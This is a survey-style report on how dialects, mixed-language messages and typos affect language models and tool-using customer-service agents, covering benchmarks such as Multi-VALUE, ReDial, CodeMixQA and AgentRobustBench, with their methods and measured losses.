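1. A parser labels the parts of the sentence. "The keyboard in my order" is the subject of a passive verb, and "the courier" did the scratching.
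2. The program finds a rule that fits. Singapore English can form a passive with "give", and the atlas rates this feature as pervasive there, so the program always applies it. It keeps the subject, adds "give", moves the courier forward and puts the verb in its base form: "The keyboard in my order give the courier scratch."
3. If the program also draws the rule that drops articles, the result is "Keyboard in my order give courier scratch."
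4. If it then draws the rule that drops prepositions, the result is "Keyboard my order give courier scratch."

The tester can easily switch on a single feature and measure its effect. The rules are meant to change the grammar and keep the meaning, so the tester can also reuse the original answer key. But by the fourth step, the sentence has lost the word that connects the keyboard to the order.

Native speakers found the individual rules reliable. When 72 speakers of ten varieties checked about 19,000 sentence pairs, 74 of 92 rules were right more than 95% of the time, and none fell below 81%. Whole sentences were less reliable, because small error rates add up when several rules change the same sentence. For questions from CoQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark, speakers accepted 82.7% of the transformed questions in Chicano English but only 66.1% in Indian English, which has more features.

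### How many features a message should have

An atlas rating describes how established a feature is in a variety, not how often a person uses it when writing to a shop. Ziems and colleagues describe a dialect as a range of options that speakers turn on, turn off and adjust to the situation. But if a message has ten places where a feature rated at 60% could appear, the program changes six of them on average, whether the customer is joking with a friend or making a formal complaint.

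The density of dialect features is a matter of degree, like the number of typos. A message with every possible feature, as in Chen and colleagues' email tests, is a stress test and doesn't represent how anyone writes.

A test by Ziems and colleagues gives some evidence of how much a high density of dialect features exaggerates the loss. They asked speakers of Indian English to correct or remove any of the program's changes they found ungrammatical. BERT, a small language model of the time, scored 77.2 on the standard questions, 70.8 on the program's version and 72.3 on the corrected version. The program's version therefore exaggerated the loss by 1.5 points, about a quarter of the 6.4-point drop. The true exaggeration could be larger, because the speakers were editing the program's output, and someone writing freely might use fewer dialect features.

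A similar model scored 13.0 points lower on the program's Singapore English version, the largest drop among the five varieties tested, but there was no corrected version to compare it with.

### Conversations written by a language model

*Multi-VALUE* leaves vocabulary alone because word choice rarely follows general rules. Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *DialectLLM*, used language models to change vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. Their system covers nine national varieties of English and works in stages:

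1. A model writes a conversation in SAE around a word that differs between countries, such as "parking lot".
2. A model replaces words and spellings, so that an Australian version might have "car park" and "colour".
3. A model applies grammatical rules one at a time. Native speakers' ratings set the probability of each rule, on the same scale as in *Multi-VALUE*.
4. Further checks undo changes of vocabulary or spelling that the ratings don't support and add ones that the model missed.

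Applying one rule at a time is slow, but the models still tended to drift back to standard grammar when explicitly told to use dialect grammar.

Ratings from the native speakers, many of them linguists, matched the atlas for only 34% of features on average, and for 18% in Indian English. The speakers also found early versions of the conversations too extreme, so they helped Oh and colleagues rewrite the instructions. One rule in the atlas covers plural forms of "you" in general, but a model needs the specific form used in each country, such as "y'all" or "youse". The models were also unreliable sources on dialect. One changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australians, who say "eggplant".

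Some mistakes changed the meaning. An earlier system, Trans-EnV, gave its model an example that changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum." The rule concerned only tense, but a model that copies the example also deletes dates, so "It rained on Monday" becomes "It has rained." In a customer-service test, that could remove the delivery date the agent needs, so dates should be on the list of protected literals even when the tester changes only grammar.

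Native speakers of six varieties preferred *DialectLLM*'s conversations to Trans-EnV's about 99% of the time, partly because Trans-EnV's were poor. For example, an Irish customer in Trans-EnV asks "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators considered archaic. The result doesn't show that speakers would mistake *DialectLLM*'s text for a real person's. *DialectLLM* also builds every conversation around a word that varies between countries, which makes its text more distinctive than most real messages.

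*DialectLLM* keeps separate lists of dialect features for the user and the assistant. The annotators thought an assistant should avoid up to 90% of the grammatical features in the atlas, depending on the variety. When native speakers compared two versions of a reply, they preferred the one with fewer dialect features in 81% of pairs and the one with more in 4%. A tester should therefore give the full list only to the simulated user, and a grader shouldn't reward an assistant for imitating the user's dialect.

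### Rewriting by native speakers

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, built ReDial, a set of 1,216 questions paired with rewrites in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The questions came from seven benchmarks of programming, logic, arithmetic and planning. The researchers paid 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite them, and writers with a computer science background handled the programming questions. Other AAVE speakers checked and edited each rewrite for naturalness, and people who don't speak AAVE checked that it kept the essential information. GPT-4o then flagged possible errors, but a person made every decision to send a question back.

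The writers used phrasing that no list of grammatical rules would produce. For example, where a standard question says "encode the answer", the AAVE version might say "wrap it up". Lin and colleagues also applied rule-based AAVE features to the standard questions at increasing density. The models' performance generally fell further as density increased, but even at the highest density it fell less than with the speakers' versions. A rule-based test can therefore exaggerate a dialect's grammar and still underestimate the loss in performance, because it leaves out the dialect's vocabulary and idiom.

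People asked to rewrite a logic puzzle in AAVE may use more dialect than they would in a message to a chatbot, especially as many speakers shift towards standard English when they use such systems. Rewriting can also make a question less clear. Lin and colleagues list ambiguous comparisons and unclear references to quantities among the difficulties, and these might confuse a human reader too. Having AAVE speakers solve both versions would show how much of the loss comes from unclear questions.

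ParallelAAVE starts from real tweets in AAVE, which people then rewrote in standard English, so none of its dialect text was written for the dataset. It has the most natural dialect text of the four sources, but tweets are not requests and have no correct answer, so researchers can't use them to test whether an assistant completes a task. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) uses it alongside ReDial and *Multi-VALUE*.

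| | Control over features | Main risk | Native speakers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-VALUE* | High: each feature has its own switch | Too much grammar, no vocabulary | Accepted 66% of Indian and 83% of Chicano English questions |
| *DialectLLM* | Moderate: ratings set the odds, but a model makes the edits | A model's mistaken or stereotyped idea of a dialect | Preferred it to Trans-EnV about 99% of the time |
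| ReDial | Low: each writer chooses | Writers may exaggerate or make a question less clear | A second speaker edited each rewrite |
| ParallelAAVE | None: the tweets already exist | Little resemblance to requests | Speakers wrote the dialect side themselves |

A reasonable compromise for an agent test is to have dialect speakers rewrite a modest number of requests, and to use rule-based rewrites to find which grammatical features cause problems.

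### How large the loss is

When Lin and colleagues ran ReDial in late 2024, average accuracy across their models fell from 59.7% on the standard questions to 52.9% on the AAVE ones. GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, mainly because its accuracy on the planning questions dropped from 78.3% to 31.2%. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced the planning drop to 10 points and the overall drop to 4.3. OpenAI's o1, which always reasons before it answers, lost 2.6 points overall.

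Yang repeated the test in 2026 with newer models and 1,200 of the questions. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning, with the drop without it in the last column:

| Model | SAE | AAVE | Drop in points | Drop without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Larger Qwen3 | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
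| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Scores were higher for SAE in all 16 comparisons. Wang's rule of thumb for paired tests gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for the larger Gemma model, so GPT-5.5's loss with reasoning is very unlikely to be chance, while Gemma's could be. GPT-5.5's loss of 3.1 points means its failure rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, about a third more failures.

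The average loss in 2026 was about half that in 2024, but the two tests aren't directly comparable because Yang changed the format of the questions, rewrote some instructions and corrected mistakes. Some of the corrections, such as repairing the grammar of arithmetic problems, may have helped only the standard versions, which would widen the gap slightly. Reasoning no longer reduced the loss on average, but this comparison is also imperfect because most models without reasoning got almost every planning question wrong in both versions, so their scores could hardly fall further.

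Both tests use single questions with one correct answer each. Oh and colleagues gave 17 models whole conversations of up to eight turns. The two tasks were to identify the user's variety of English and to choose the reply that suited it. The best models, such as Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025, were right only about 70% of the time. Every model averaged below 40% on Canadian English, which models often mistook for American. Accuracy was lowest on the conversations with the most dialect grammar.

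Oh and colleagues argue that such mistakes lead to worse ones. If a British customer orders "red pants", an assistant that assumes the customer is American will buy trousers instead of underwear. That is plausible for words whose meaning differs between countries, but neither task measures whether an assistant carries out a request. An agent can exchange a Canadian's keyboard without knowing that the customer is Canadian. The 70% figure is therefore better evidence of how well a model can adapt its style than of how many dialect speakers it would fail.

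### Looking for the cause

A model could do worse on dialect because of its tokenizer or some stage of its training. It could also do worse because the dialect and standard versions of a question don't mean the same thing. *The Dialect Tax* looks for differences at each of these points.

Yang checked whether the dialect texts kept the meaning of their standard versions by using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, *Multi-VALUE*'s dialect sentences scored above 0.98 against their standard versions. AAVE tweets scored 0.92 against their rewrites, and unrelated texts averaged 0.41. These scores rule out large differences in meaning but not small ones, because a wrong number or a missing "not" can change the answer to a question while leaving most of the text intact. Yang also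 ran the check on different datasets (*Multi-VALUE* and ParallelAAVE) from the one used for the accuracy results (ReDial).

**Tokens.** A tokenizer may have a single token for "building" but split "buildin'" into three. Across seven tokenizers, AAVE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average than their standard versions. Yet the number of tokens doesn't seem to determine the performance loss. *Multi-VALUE*'s Indian and Singapore English needed fewer tokens than SAE, at least partly because they drop short words, but Singapore English caused the largest loss in Ziems and colleagues' question-answering tests. Yang notes that the ranking of dialects by token length loosely follows the incomes of groups in the United States. With so few dialects, this could easily be a coincidence.

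Yang then split the questions into single characters for nine small models, so that both "building" and "buildin'" were broken up letter by letter. If the way the tokenizer splits dialect words caused the accuracy gap, this should have narrowed it. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. The way words are split when a model processes a question is therefore not enough to explain the gap. The tokenizer could still have contributed to it during training, because the models learned from text the tokenizer had split. Testing that would require training models that differ only in their tokenizers.

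**Learning from text.** During training, a model tries to predict each next token, and its parameters change according to how wrong it was. The gradient is the list of proposed changes. Yang compared the gradients that nine base models (models before they are trained as assistants) produced for pairs of texts:

| Text compared with an SAE question | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE question | 0.57 |
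| The same question with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same question with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same question in AAVE | 0.35 |
| The same question with random capital letters | 0.34 |

The gradient for an SAE question thus differed more in direction from the gradient for its AAVE version than from the gradient for an unrelated SAE question. But these gradients reflect a question's exact words as well as its meaning. Learning to predict "gon' write" requires different changes to the model than learning to predict "should write". Random capitals had about the same effect as AAVE, although they leave every word the same. The unrelated SAE questions may also be unusually similar to one another, because benchmark questions tend to share set phrases.

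The same models were worse at predicting AAVE, on average giving the correct next token a little over half the probability they gave it in SAE. This fits the idea that their training data contained little AAVE, but unfamiliarity may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues added typos to standard questions until they were as hard to predict as the AAVE versions, and two of the three models they tested still did worse on the AAVE versions than on the ones with typos.

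Yang reports a similar contrast. AAVE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while character errors and translations into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The second drop is surprisingly small, since deleting 15% of characters damages more than half of all five-letter words (1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56), and much lighter misspelling did more harm in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The multiple-choice format may have made damaged questions easier to answer, so dialect may not be harder for models than typos in general.

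After initial training, developers often use a reward model, which scores answers, to teach an assistant which answers people prefer. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer to the SAE and AAVE versions of each question. Eight gave significantly different scores, but not in a consistent direction. On average, they scored the answer higher after SAE for programming questions and after AAVE for logic and planning questions, though all of these differences were small. When the models scored single tokens without a question, tokens found only in dialect text generally scored higher than those found only in SAE.

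Reward models therefore don't seem to penalize AAVE uniformly, and they don't reliably correct for the earlier differences. This inconsistency may not affect assistants at all, because developers mainly use the scores to compare answers to the same question. A reward model that scored every answer to an AAVE question slightly lower would still rank the answers in the same order.

Yang found differences at every stage and concludes that the disadvantage builds up across them. But Yang trained no models, so the measurements can't show which differences cause the wrong answers. The most direct evidence about the cause comes from Ziems and colleagues. Their small models regained most of the performance they had lost on dialect after training on dialect text, which suggests that a lack of such training was a large part of the problem.

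### Dialects of German

The clearest evidence on dialect in requests for action comes from German. Artemova, Blaschke and Plank (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems for Colloquial German Varieties*, tested systems that extract a request's intent, such as playing music, and its slots, which are details such as the song or artist. They wrote 18 grammatical rules based on linguistic research and applied them to four datasets. "Spiele das Lied von Eddie Vinson" ("Play the song by Eddie Vinson") became "Tue das Lied vom Vinson Eddie spielen", roughly "Do the song by the Vinson Eddie play". The system then mistook the request for a search and mislabelled part of the artist's name.

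The table shows the average loss for six models that had learned the task only from English examples.

| Rules applied | Intent accuracy | Slot score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 69.4 |
| One at a time | −0.3 | −2.8 |
| All 18 | −4.6 | −21.6 |

The systems usually still recognised what the user wanted but lost the details (the slots). The rule that most harmed intent recognition put the surname first, as many German speakers do in conversation. A user who gives their name as "Rossi Yusuf" could cause an agent the same trouble at the identity check, even though every letter is correct. When models were trained on German examples, applying all 18 rules lowered slot scores by only 6.3 points, so much of the damage in the other models arose because they performed the task poorly in German.

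These small models predate today's assistants, so the size of the losses won't carry over, but the problem of density will. The 18 features come from different parts of the German-speaking area, and a sentence that combines them belongs to no dialect. Speakers can also misjudge features from other regions. Two native speakers rated the fluency of 200 altered sentences, with averages of 3.9 and 4.6 out of 5. But for one regional word order, one rater averaged 5 and the other, who had not come across it before the study, averaged 1. A tester therefore needs native speakers from the right region as judges.

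Varied spelling adds a difficulty that English dialects mostly lack. Bavarian has no standard spelling, and the Bavarian Wikipedia encourages contributors to spell words as they see fit. *Make Every Letter Count* (Litschko, Blaschke and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 2.6 Bavarian spellings for each German word that had a match. The spellings of "zweisprachig" ("bilingual"), for example, include "zwaasprochig" and "zwaspråchig". The researchers asked nine language models whether a Bavarian word was a translation of a German one, an inflected form of it or unrelated. The best model scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always answering "unrelated" would score 0.30. Showing the models the word in a sentence made their judgements worse on average but helped them translate.

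A typo rate has little meaning for a dialect with no standard spelling, because there is nothing to count errors against. A tester can instead collect several spellings that people actually use and check whether the assistant handles each one the same way.

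## Mixed-language messages

Many bilingual people switch languages as they write. The switch can come between sentences, within a sentence or even within a word:

| Where the switch comes | Example |
|---|---|
| Between sentences | I'd like to exchange my keyboard. ¿Tienen uno más silencioso? |
| Within a sentence | Quiero cambiar el mechanical keyboard por uno con clicky switches. |
| Within a word | 송편s |

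In the second example, Spanish is the matrix language, meaning the one that supplies the grammar. It sets the word order and provides small words such as "el" and "por", while English contributes only "mechanical keyboard" and "clicky switches". The third example comes from *When Language Learners Code-Switch*, for which Park, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded Korean students practising English. The student added an English plural "-s" to 송편 (songpyeon), a kind of rice cake.

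People may also write one language in another's letters, which is called transliteration. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" ("What do I have to do to get this loan?"). The matrix language is Hindi, which has its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters on their phones. Like Bavarian, Hindi in Latin letters has no standard spelling to count typos against.

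### Making mixed-language messages

The simplest way to create mixed-language messages is to swap words using a dictionary. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) did this with Hindi questions, replacing some nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones, because natural mixed questions were unavailable. But this method doesn't account for context. The Spanish for "key" is "tecla" on a keyboard and "llave" for a door, so using the wrong word changes the problem the customer is describing.

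In *Lost in the Mix*, Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to swap nouns in two steps. The model replaced the nouns in an English sentence with blanks, then filled the blanks with words from a translation of the same sentence. Yusuf's request might become "I'd like to exchange the mechanical teclado". For comparison, they made versions with about 20% of words switched at random.

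A tester can also ask a model to rewrite the whole message. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to mix 1,000 English questions about obscure facts with each of 12 languages. The resulting benchmark, CodeMixQA, also includes transliterated versions for four of the languages, for a total of 16 variants.

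Human rewriting is slower, but people can judge what sounds natural. For *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), three native Chinese speakers rewrote 455 search queries by hand in a mixture of English and Chinese. One person rewrote each query, and another checked the result and could edit or discard it. The same three people also made a Japanese set, which may be less natural because they are native speakers of Chinese.

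### Natural wording or high scores

Winata and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 four instructions, then had native speakers rate 100 questions of each kind in each language. The table shows the average ratings and the average F1 score (out of 100) of 11 models that answered the questions.

| Instruction | Naturalness (1 to 5) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (English only) | | 16.9 |
| Switch words at random | 3.53 | 14.5 |
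| Switch naturally | 3.68 | 14.6 |
| Switch naturally, keep English grammar | 2.99 | 14.9 |
| Switch naturally, keep the other language's grammar | 3.88 | 14.4 |

Text with the other language's grammar sounded more natural than text with English grammar in all 16 variants, but models scored slightly lower on it. The difference in naturalness is much better established than the difference in scores, which averages half a point but falls below 0.1 points without two models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B. Ease of generation alone is still a poor reason to choose English grammar, since the messages will look less like real ones and may be easier for some models to answer.

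### The measured losses

Winata and colleagues found that the average score fell by about 11% in relative terms, or only 2.3 points. GPT-4.1, the strongest model, fell from 40.1 to 36.8. Several small models lost almost nothing, but they answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly even in English.

They also report that denser mixing went with smaller losses. One of their measures of density is the code-mixing index:

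CMI = (N − M + P) / N

Here N is the number of words, M is the number of words in the most common language, and P is the number of places where the language changes. "Quiero cambiar el mechanical keyboard por uno con clicky switches" has ten words, six of them Spanish, and changes language three times, so its CMI is (10 − 6 + 3) / 10 = 0.7.

The versions with English grammar had the highest average CMI and the highest scores, so their grammar may explain the scores as well as their density does. Das and colleagues found that scores fell as more Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil, written in Latin letters, was mixed into English. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% on their seven tasks in English, and 63.4%, 61.9% and 61.2% at three increasing levels of mixing. The two results don't really conflict, because each level replaced more of the English, whereas a high CMI can also come from switching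 between languages more often. Das and colleagues' figures need some caution because three different models have identical results at every level.

Mohamed and colleagues tested reading comprehension, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. These are some models' average accuracies with nouns from four languages swapped into English text:

| Model | English only | Arabic nouns | German nouns | French nouns | Chinese nouns |
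|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 59% | 48% | 51% | 52% | 51% |
| Qwen 7B | 61% | 52% | 55% | 56% | 57% |
| ALLaM 7B | 58% | 55% | 52% | 53% | 53% |
| Llama 70B | 70% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 72B | 69% | 65% | 66% | 65% | 65% |

The two large models lost 3 or 4 points, while Llama 8B lost 7 to 11. ALLaM, which specialises in Arabic, handled Arabic nouns best. Mohamed and colleagues expected random switches to do more harm than grammatical ones, but the losses were similar, possibly because nouns carry much of a question's meaning, while random switches often fall on less important words.

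*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put whole parts of a test question, such as the instructions or an answer option, into another language. Larger models did not necessarily do better than smaller ones on these mixed-language questions.

### Which clean version to compare with

When Mohamed and colleagues put English words into text in other languages, the models' accuracy often rose. Mistral 7B scored 35% on Arabic text and 48% when some nouns were in English. ALLaM, which already handled Arabic well, gained only 1 percentage point.

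The size and even the direction of the effect therefore depend on the clean baseline. If a customer writes in Arabic with some English words, a comparison with English messages mostly measures how well the assistant handles Arabic, while a comparison with Arabic messages measures the effect of mixing. A tester needs both comparisons to find out why customers' requests fail.

### Searching for documents

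An assistant that looks things up can fail at the search step, before the language model reads anything. BM25, the search method that did badly with long-winded requests, matches words, so 键盘 ("keyboard") in a query doesn't raise the score of an English document about keyboards.

Zeng and colleagues left the documents in English and changed only the queries. They measured nDCG@10, which rates the ranking of the top ten results from 0 to 100. On a collection of arguments, Chinese–English queries lowered BM25's score from 60.3 to 37.7. The score of e5-large-v2, an English-centred method that compares meanings, fell from 42.5 to 22.9, and that of the best multilingual method of this kind, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fell from 75.8 to 68.6. Losses were much smaller on programming questions, where BM25's score rose.

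For a wider test, they had a model rewrite material for 11 tasks in nine languages mixed with English. The largest drop in an overall score was 27%, again for e5-large-v2. A problem with one task, reordering technical questions, may have exaggerated these results. With Japanese–English text, a small Qwen model's score on this task fell from 63.1 to 37.3, while its scores in the other six categories fell by no more than 6 points. The other two models also lost far more on this task than on most others.

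### Agents and conversations

Most of this evidence comes from single questions and searches. *IRTIQA* (Hashmat, Javed and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test of tool-using agents. It transl. the instructions for several benchmarks into Urdu, and into a mixture that keeps Urdu grammar but uses some English words. Code, file paths and tools stay the same. The benchmarks include AppWorld, in which an agent carries out 168 everyday tasks in simulated apps, and SkillsBench, which has 87 professional tasks.

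| Benchmark | Model | English | Urdu | Urdu and English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma 4 31B | 60.7% | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| AppWorld | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| SkillsBench | Gemma 4 31B | 36.8% | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| SkillsBench | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5% | 12.6% | 14.2% |

Both models lost 11.3 points on AppWorld when the instructions mixed languages. Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of about 4 points for a test of this size, so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance. However, in their own tests on subsets, Hashmat and colleagues found a significant AppWorld difference only for a small Qwen model, and they did not run such a test for Gemma.

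Mixing languages seems to have added little to the losses. Gemma completed only one task fewer with mixed instructions than with pure Urdu, and in the other three rows results were better with the mixture than with Urdu. The losses also depended on the task. Both models identified the intent of short commands equally well in all three versions, with accuracy above 97%, so a test of intent recognition would not have revealed the losses.

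In these tests, nobody plays the user, so the agent can't ask what an instruction means. Conversational benchmarks in other languages include a user, but they usually compare one language with another. In *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), voice agents completed nearly as many tasks in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi as in English, but their completion rate was 14.7 points lower in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin. In a Japanese benchmark that *J-tau* uses for comparison, the simulated user is told to speak "entirely in Japanese". No published test yet appears to compare simulated customers who mix languages during a live conversation with a tool-using agent with a control group who don't.

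### Replies in the wrong language

An assistant can understand a mixed-language message and still reply in a language the user didn't expect. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of reply language separately, using Korean and English. When a single message mixed the two, the right reply language was the matrix language. When a user wrote an instruction in one language about a text in the other, the right reply language depended on the task. For example, a user who asks a question in Korean about an English essay expects an answer in Korean, but a user who asks in Korean for the essay to be edited expects the edited version in English. Native speakers checked these expectations.

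Five models replied in the right language 61% to 86% of the time for mixed sentences and 58% to 68% of the time for instructions about a text. All five were almost always right when the prompt named the reply language, so their difficulty was in working out which language to use. Real users seldom specify the language; only 45 did so in 335 mixed Korean–English conversations from WildChat.

The models were biased towards replying in languages other than English. GPT-5.1 replied in English to only 8.8% of English questions that contained some Chinese. The models were more likely to reply to Korean–English messages in Korean when more of the characters were Korean or the last word was Korean. A customer who ends an English request with the name of a Korean dish might therefore get a Korean reply. Training on suitable examples corrects much of this bias.

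Das and colleagues report the opposite bias for Indian languages written in Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.6 reverted to English in 36% of its replies, and some small models did so in more than 99%. But the study's measure may count Hindi written in Latin letters as English. Das and colleagues attribute the 99.9% rate in their own fine-tuned models to the Latin script of the replies, not to a failure to answer in the right language.

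τ-bench's database check would miss these errors, because the agent can record the right exchange and confirm it in the wrong language. The simulated user may not reveal the problem either, since the language model playing Yusuf can probably read the reply and carry on, while a real customer might not. A tester should therefore record the language of each reply as a separate result.

Having a chatbot copy the customer's mix of languages is also risky. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025), Spanish–English bilinguals guided a GPT-4 chatbot along a route on a map or followed its directions. The researchers varied how the chatbot mixed the two languages. When it switched at random or produced phrases bilinguals don't use, such as "la fork", people enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

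### How often people really switch

Park and colleagues compared simulated switching with real switching. Over six weeks, 39 Korean university students practised spoken English with an AI partner, producing a dataset called LAKE. Without being told to, they switched languages in 7.2% of their messages. The rate was 12.0% when the partner said it understood Korean and 3.4% when it was set up to understand only English. Words found in English dictionaries, such as "kimchi", didn't count as switches.

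The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash play similar students. They told the models in the prompt that the student naturally switches languages but needn't do so in every reply.

| | Real students | GPT-6.1 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a switch | 7.2% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| *Share of switches that:* | | | |
| come between sentences | 2.5% | 50.7% | 31.1% |
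| refer to Korean culture | 44.4% | 1.1% | 16.4% |
| express a feeling | 4.1% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| repeat a meaning in the other language | 2.6% | 5.9% | 24.0% |
| correct the partner's misunderstanding | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| have no stated purpose | 27.8% | 56.0% | 32.7% |

Giving the models a list of the real students' reasons for switching, with examples, made some of the purposes more realistic but left the switching rate at 70% to 75%. The results on purposes are less reliable than the rates because GPT-6.1 Sol labelled the purposes of the simulated switches, and its labels for real switches matched human labels only 72% of the time. The prompt may also have encouraged switching by mentioning it.

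A simulator that switches ten times too often can greatly exaggerate how many customers will have trouble. Suppose each mixed message has an independent 5% chance of making the task fail, and a customer sends eight messages. If s is the share of messages that are mixed, the chance of failure from mixing is:

1 − (1 − 0.05s)⁸

This is about 3% if 7.2% of messages mix languages and about 26% if 75% do. A business that relied on the higher estimate might spend months fixing a problem that affects few of its customers.

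The simulator can also make individual switches look too easy. Real students often used Korean for food and holidays, including words an assistant may not recognize. When one student mentioned 겨자 (mustard), the partner took it for 교자 (dumplings), either because speech recognition transcribed it wrongly or the language model didn't recognize it. The student corrected the mistake, which the simulated students never did. A test with too many easy switches could therefore overstate how often customers have trouble but miss the words that cause it.

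Real language switches cluster in certain conversations, so matching the average rate isn't enough to make a simulator realistic. The students sent about 14 messages per conversation. If each message had the same 7.2% chance of containing a switch, about 65% of conversations would contain at least one, but only 36.6% did. A simulator should therefore have some customers switch often and many never switch.

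The pattern also differs between communities. The Korean students nearly always switched within a sentence, usually for a noun or two. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), students in Curaçao and Aruba usually changed language from one message to the next and rarely mixed languages within a message. Swapping nouns from another language into an English sentence would therefore imitate the Korean students fairly well but not the Caribbean ones. A tester should take the rate and pattern of switching from the assistant's own customers if possible. Without such data, it is better to report the loss separately for conversations with and without switches, so that others can apply their own rates.

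## Tool-using agents given misspelled or noisy instructions

A chatbot that misreads a typo gives a wrong answer. An agent can also copy the typo, for example into a search that finds nothing or into a delivery address that the shop saves. But an agent has more ways to recover, because it can look things up and ask the customer.

### One misspelled request, step by step

Suppose Yusuf writes: "Yusuf Rosi, 19122. Want to exchnage the keybord in order #W2378156 for one with clicky swiches. Also my new adress is 14 Elm Steet." The agent handles this in five steps:

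1. Reading the request. The agent has to work out that Yusuf wants an exchange and a change of address. "Exchnage" and "keybord" are easy to recover from the context.
2. Choosing a tool. A typo is unlikely to make the agent call the returns tool instead of the exchange tool. There is more risk when the user names a tool. *AgentRobustBench* cites a 2023 bug report for LlamaIndex, a framework for building agents. A user had mistyped a tool's name, the agent copied the mistake into its call, and the program crashed because no such tool existed. A system that lets the model choose only from the listed tools prevents this.
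3. Filling in the arguments, which are the values the tool needs. The agent copies "Rosi" and the order number from the message. It takes the new keyboard's item number from the shop's catalogue, so "swiches" does no harm once the agent has understood it.
4. Executing the call. A search for "Rosi" finds no customer, which tells the agent that something is wrong. It can then ask Yusuf to check the spelling or give his email address. The address tool, however, accepts "14 Elm Steet" without an error.
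5. Confirming. The agent lists the details and waits for a yes. Yusuf would probably notice the wrong keyboard, but if he overlooked "Steet" when he typed it, he may overlook it again.

In τ-bench, leaving one letter out of a street name in the final database would fail the whole task, just as recording the wrong keyboard would, even though a courier would still find the address.

### Which arguments are at risk

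The harm from a copied typo depends on what the tool does with the value:

| Argument | Example | If the agent copies the typo | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a list | The new keyboard's item number | Nothing to copy, because the value comes from the catalogue | |
| Identifier | #W2378165 for #W2378156 | The tool finds no order, or the wrong one | An error message, or another customer's name on the order |
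| Search term | "Rosi" for "Rossi" | The search finds nothing, or the wrong person | Empty results |
| Quantity, date or amount | 12 keyboards for 2 | The tool carries out the wrong action | Usually only the customer |
| Text to be saved | "14 Elm Steet" | The shop stores the typo | The agent's knowledge of spelling, or the customer |

Whether a mistyped order number matches another order depends largely on how the shop assigns its numbers. If 100,000 orders are spread at random over the ten million possible seven-digit numbers, a mistyped number will match another order about 1% of the time. If the shop numbers its orders consecutively, a number with the last digit wrong will nearly always match one. An agent can catch most of these errors by checking that the order belongs to the customer it has identified.

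An agent can reasonably correct "Steet" to "Street" automatically, but doing the same with names is risky. "Jonh" is probably a typo for "John", but an agent that corrects every unusual name will sometimes change one that was right. It is safer to search for the name as written, then try close spellings and ask the customer to confirm any match.

### What typos cost in AgentRobustBench

*AgentRobustBench* is the most direct test of typos in requests to agents. It combines 199 requests from five earlier benchmarks with 22 kinds of change. It tests 21 models, mostly open ones with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini. For the wording tests, the model has to write one correct tool call. Some requests include a recorded conversation, but nobody answers the model's questions.

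Only two of the 22 changes affect the wording of the user's request. The table gives average losses across the 21 models, calculated from the published results.

| Change | Average loss in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 7.7 | 3.0 to 13.1 |
| Paraphrased request | 2.1 | 1.0 gained to 8.5 lost |
| Paraphrased tool description | 0.3 | 1.5 gained to 4.5 lost |
| Paraphrased parameter description | 0.7 | 1.5 gained to 5.0 lost |
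| Duplicate or similar tools | 15.0 | 1.0 gained to 20.0 lost |
| Errors when a tool runs | 29.3 | 17.4 to 57.7 |
| Misleading information about tools | 40.8 | 31.8 to 50.9 |

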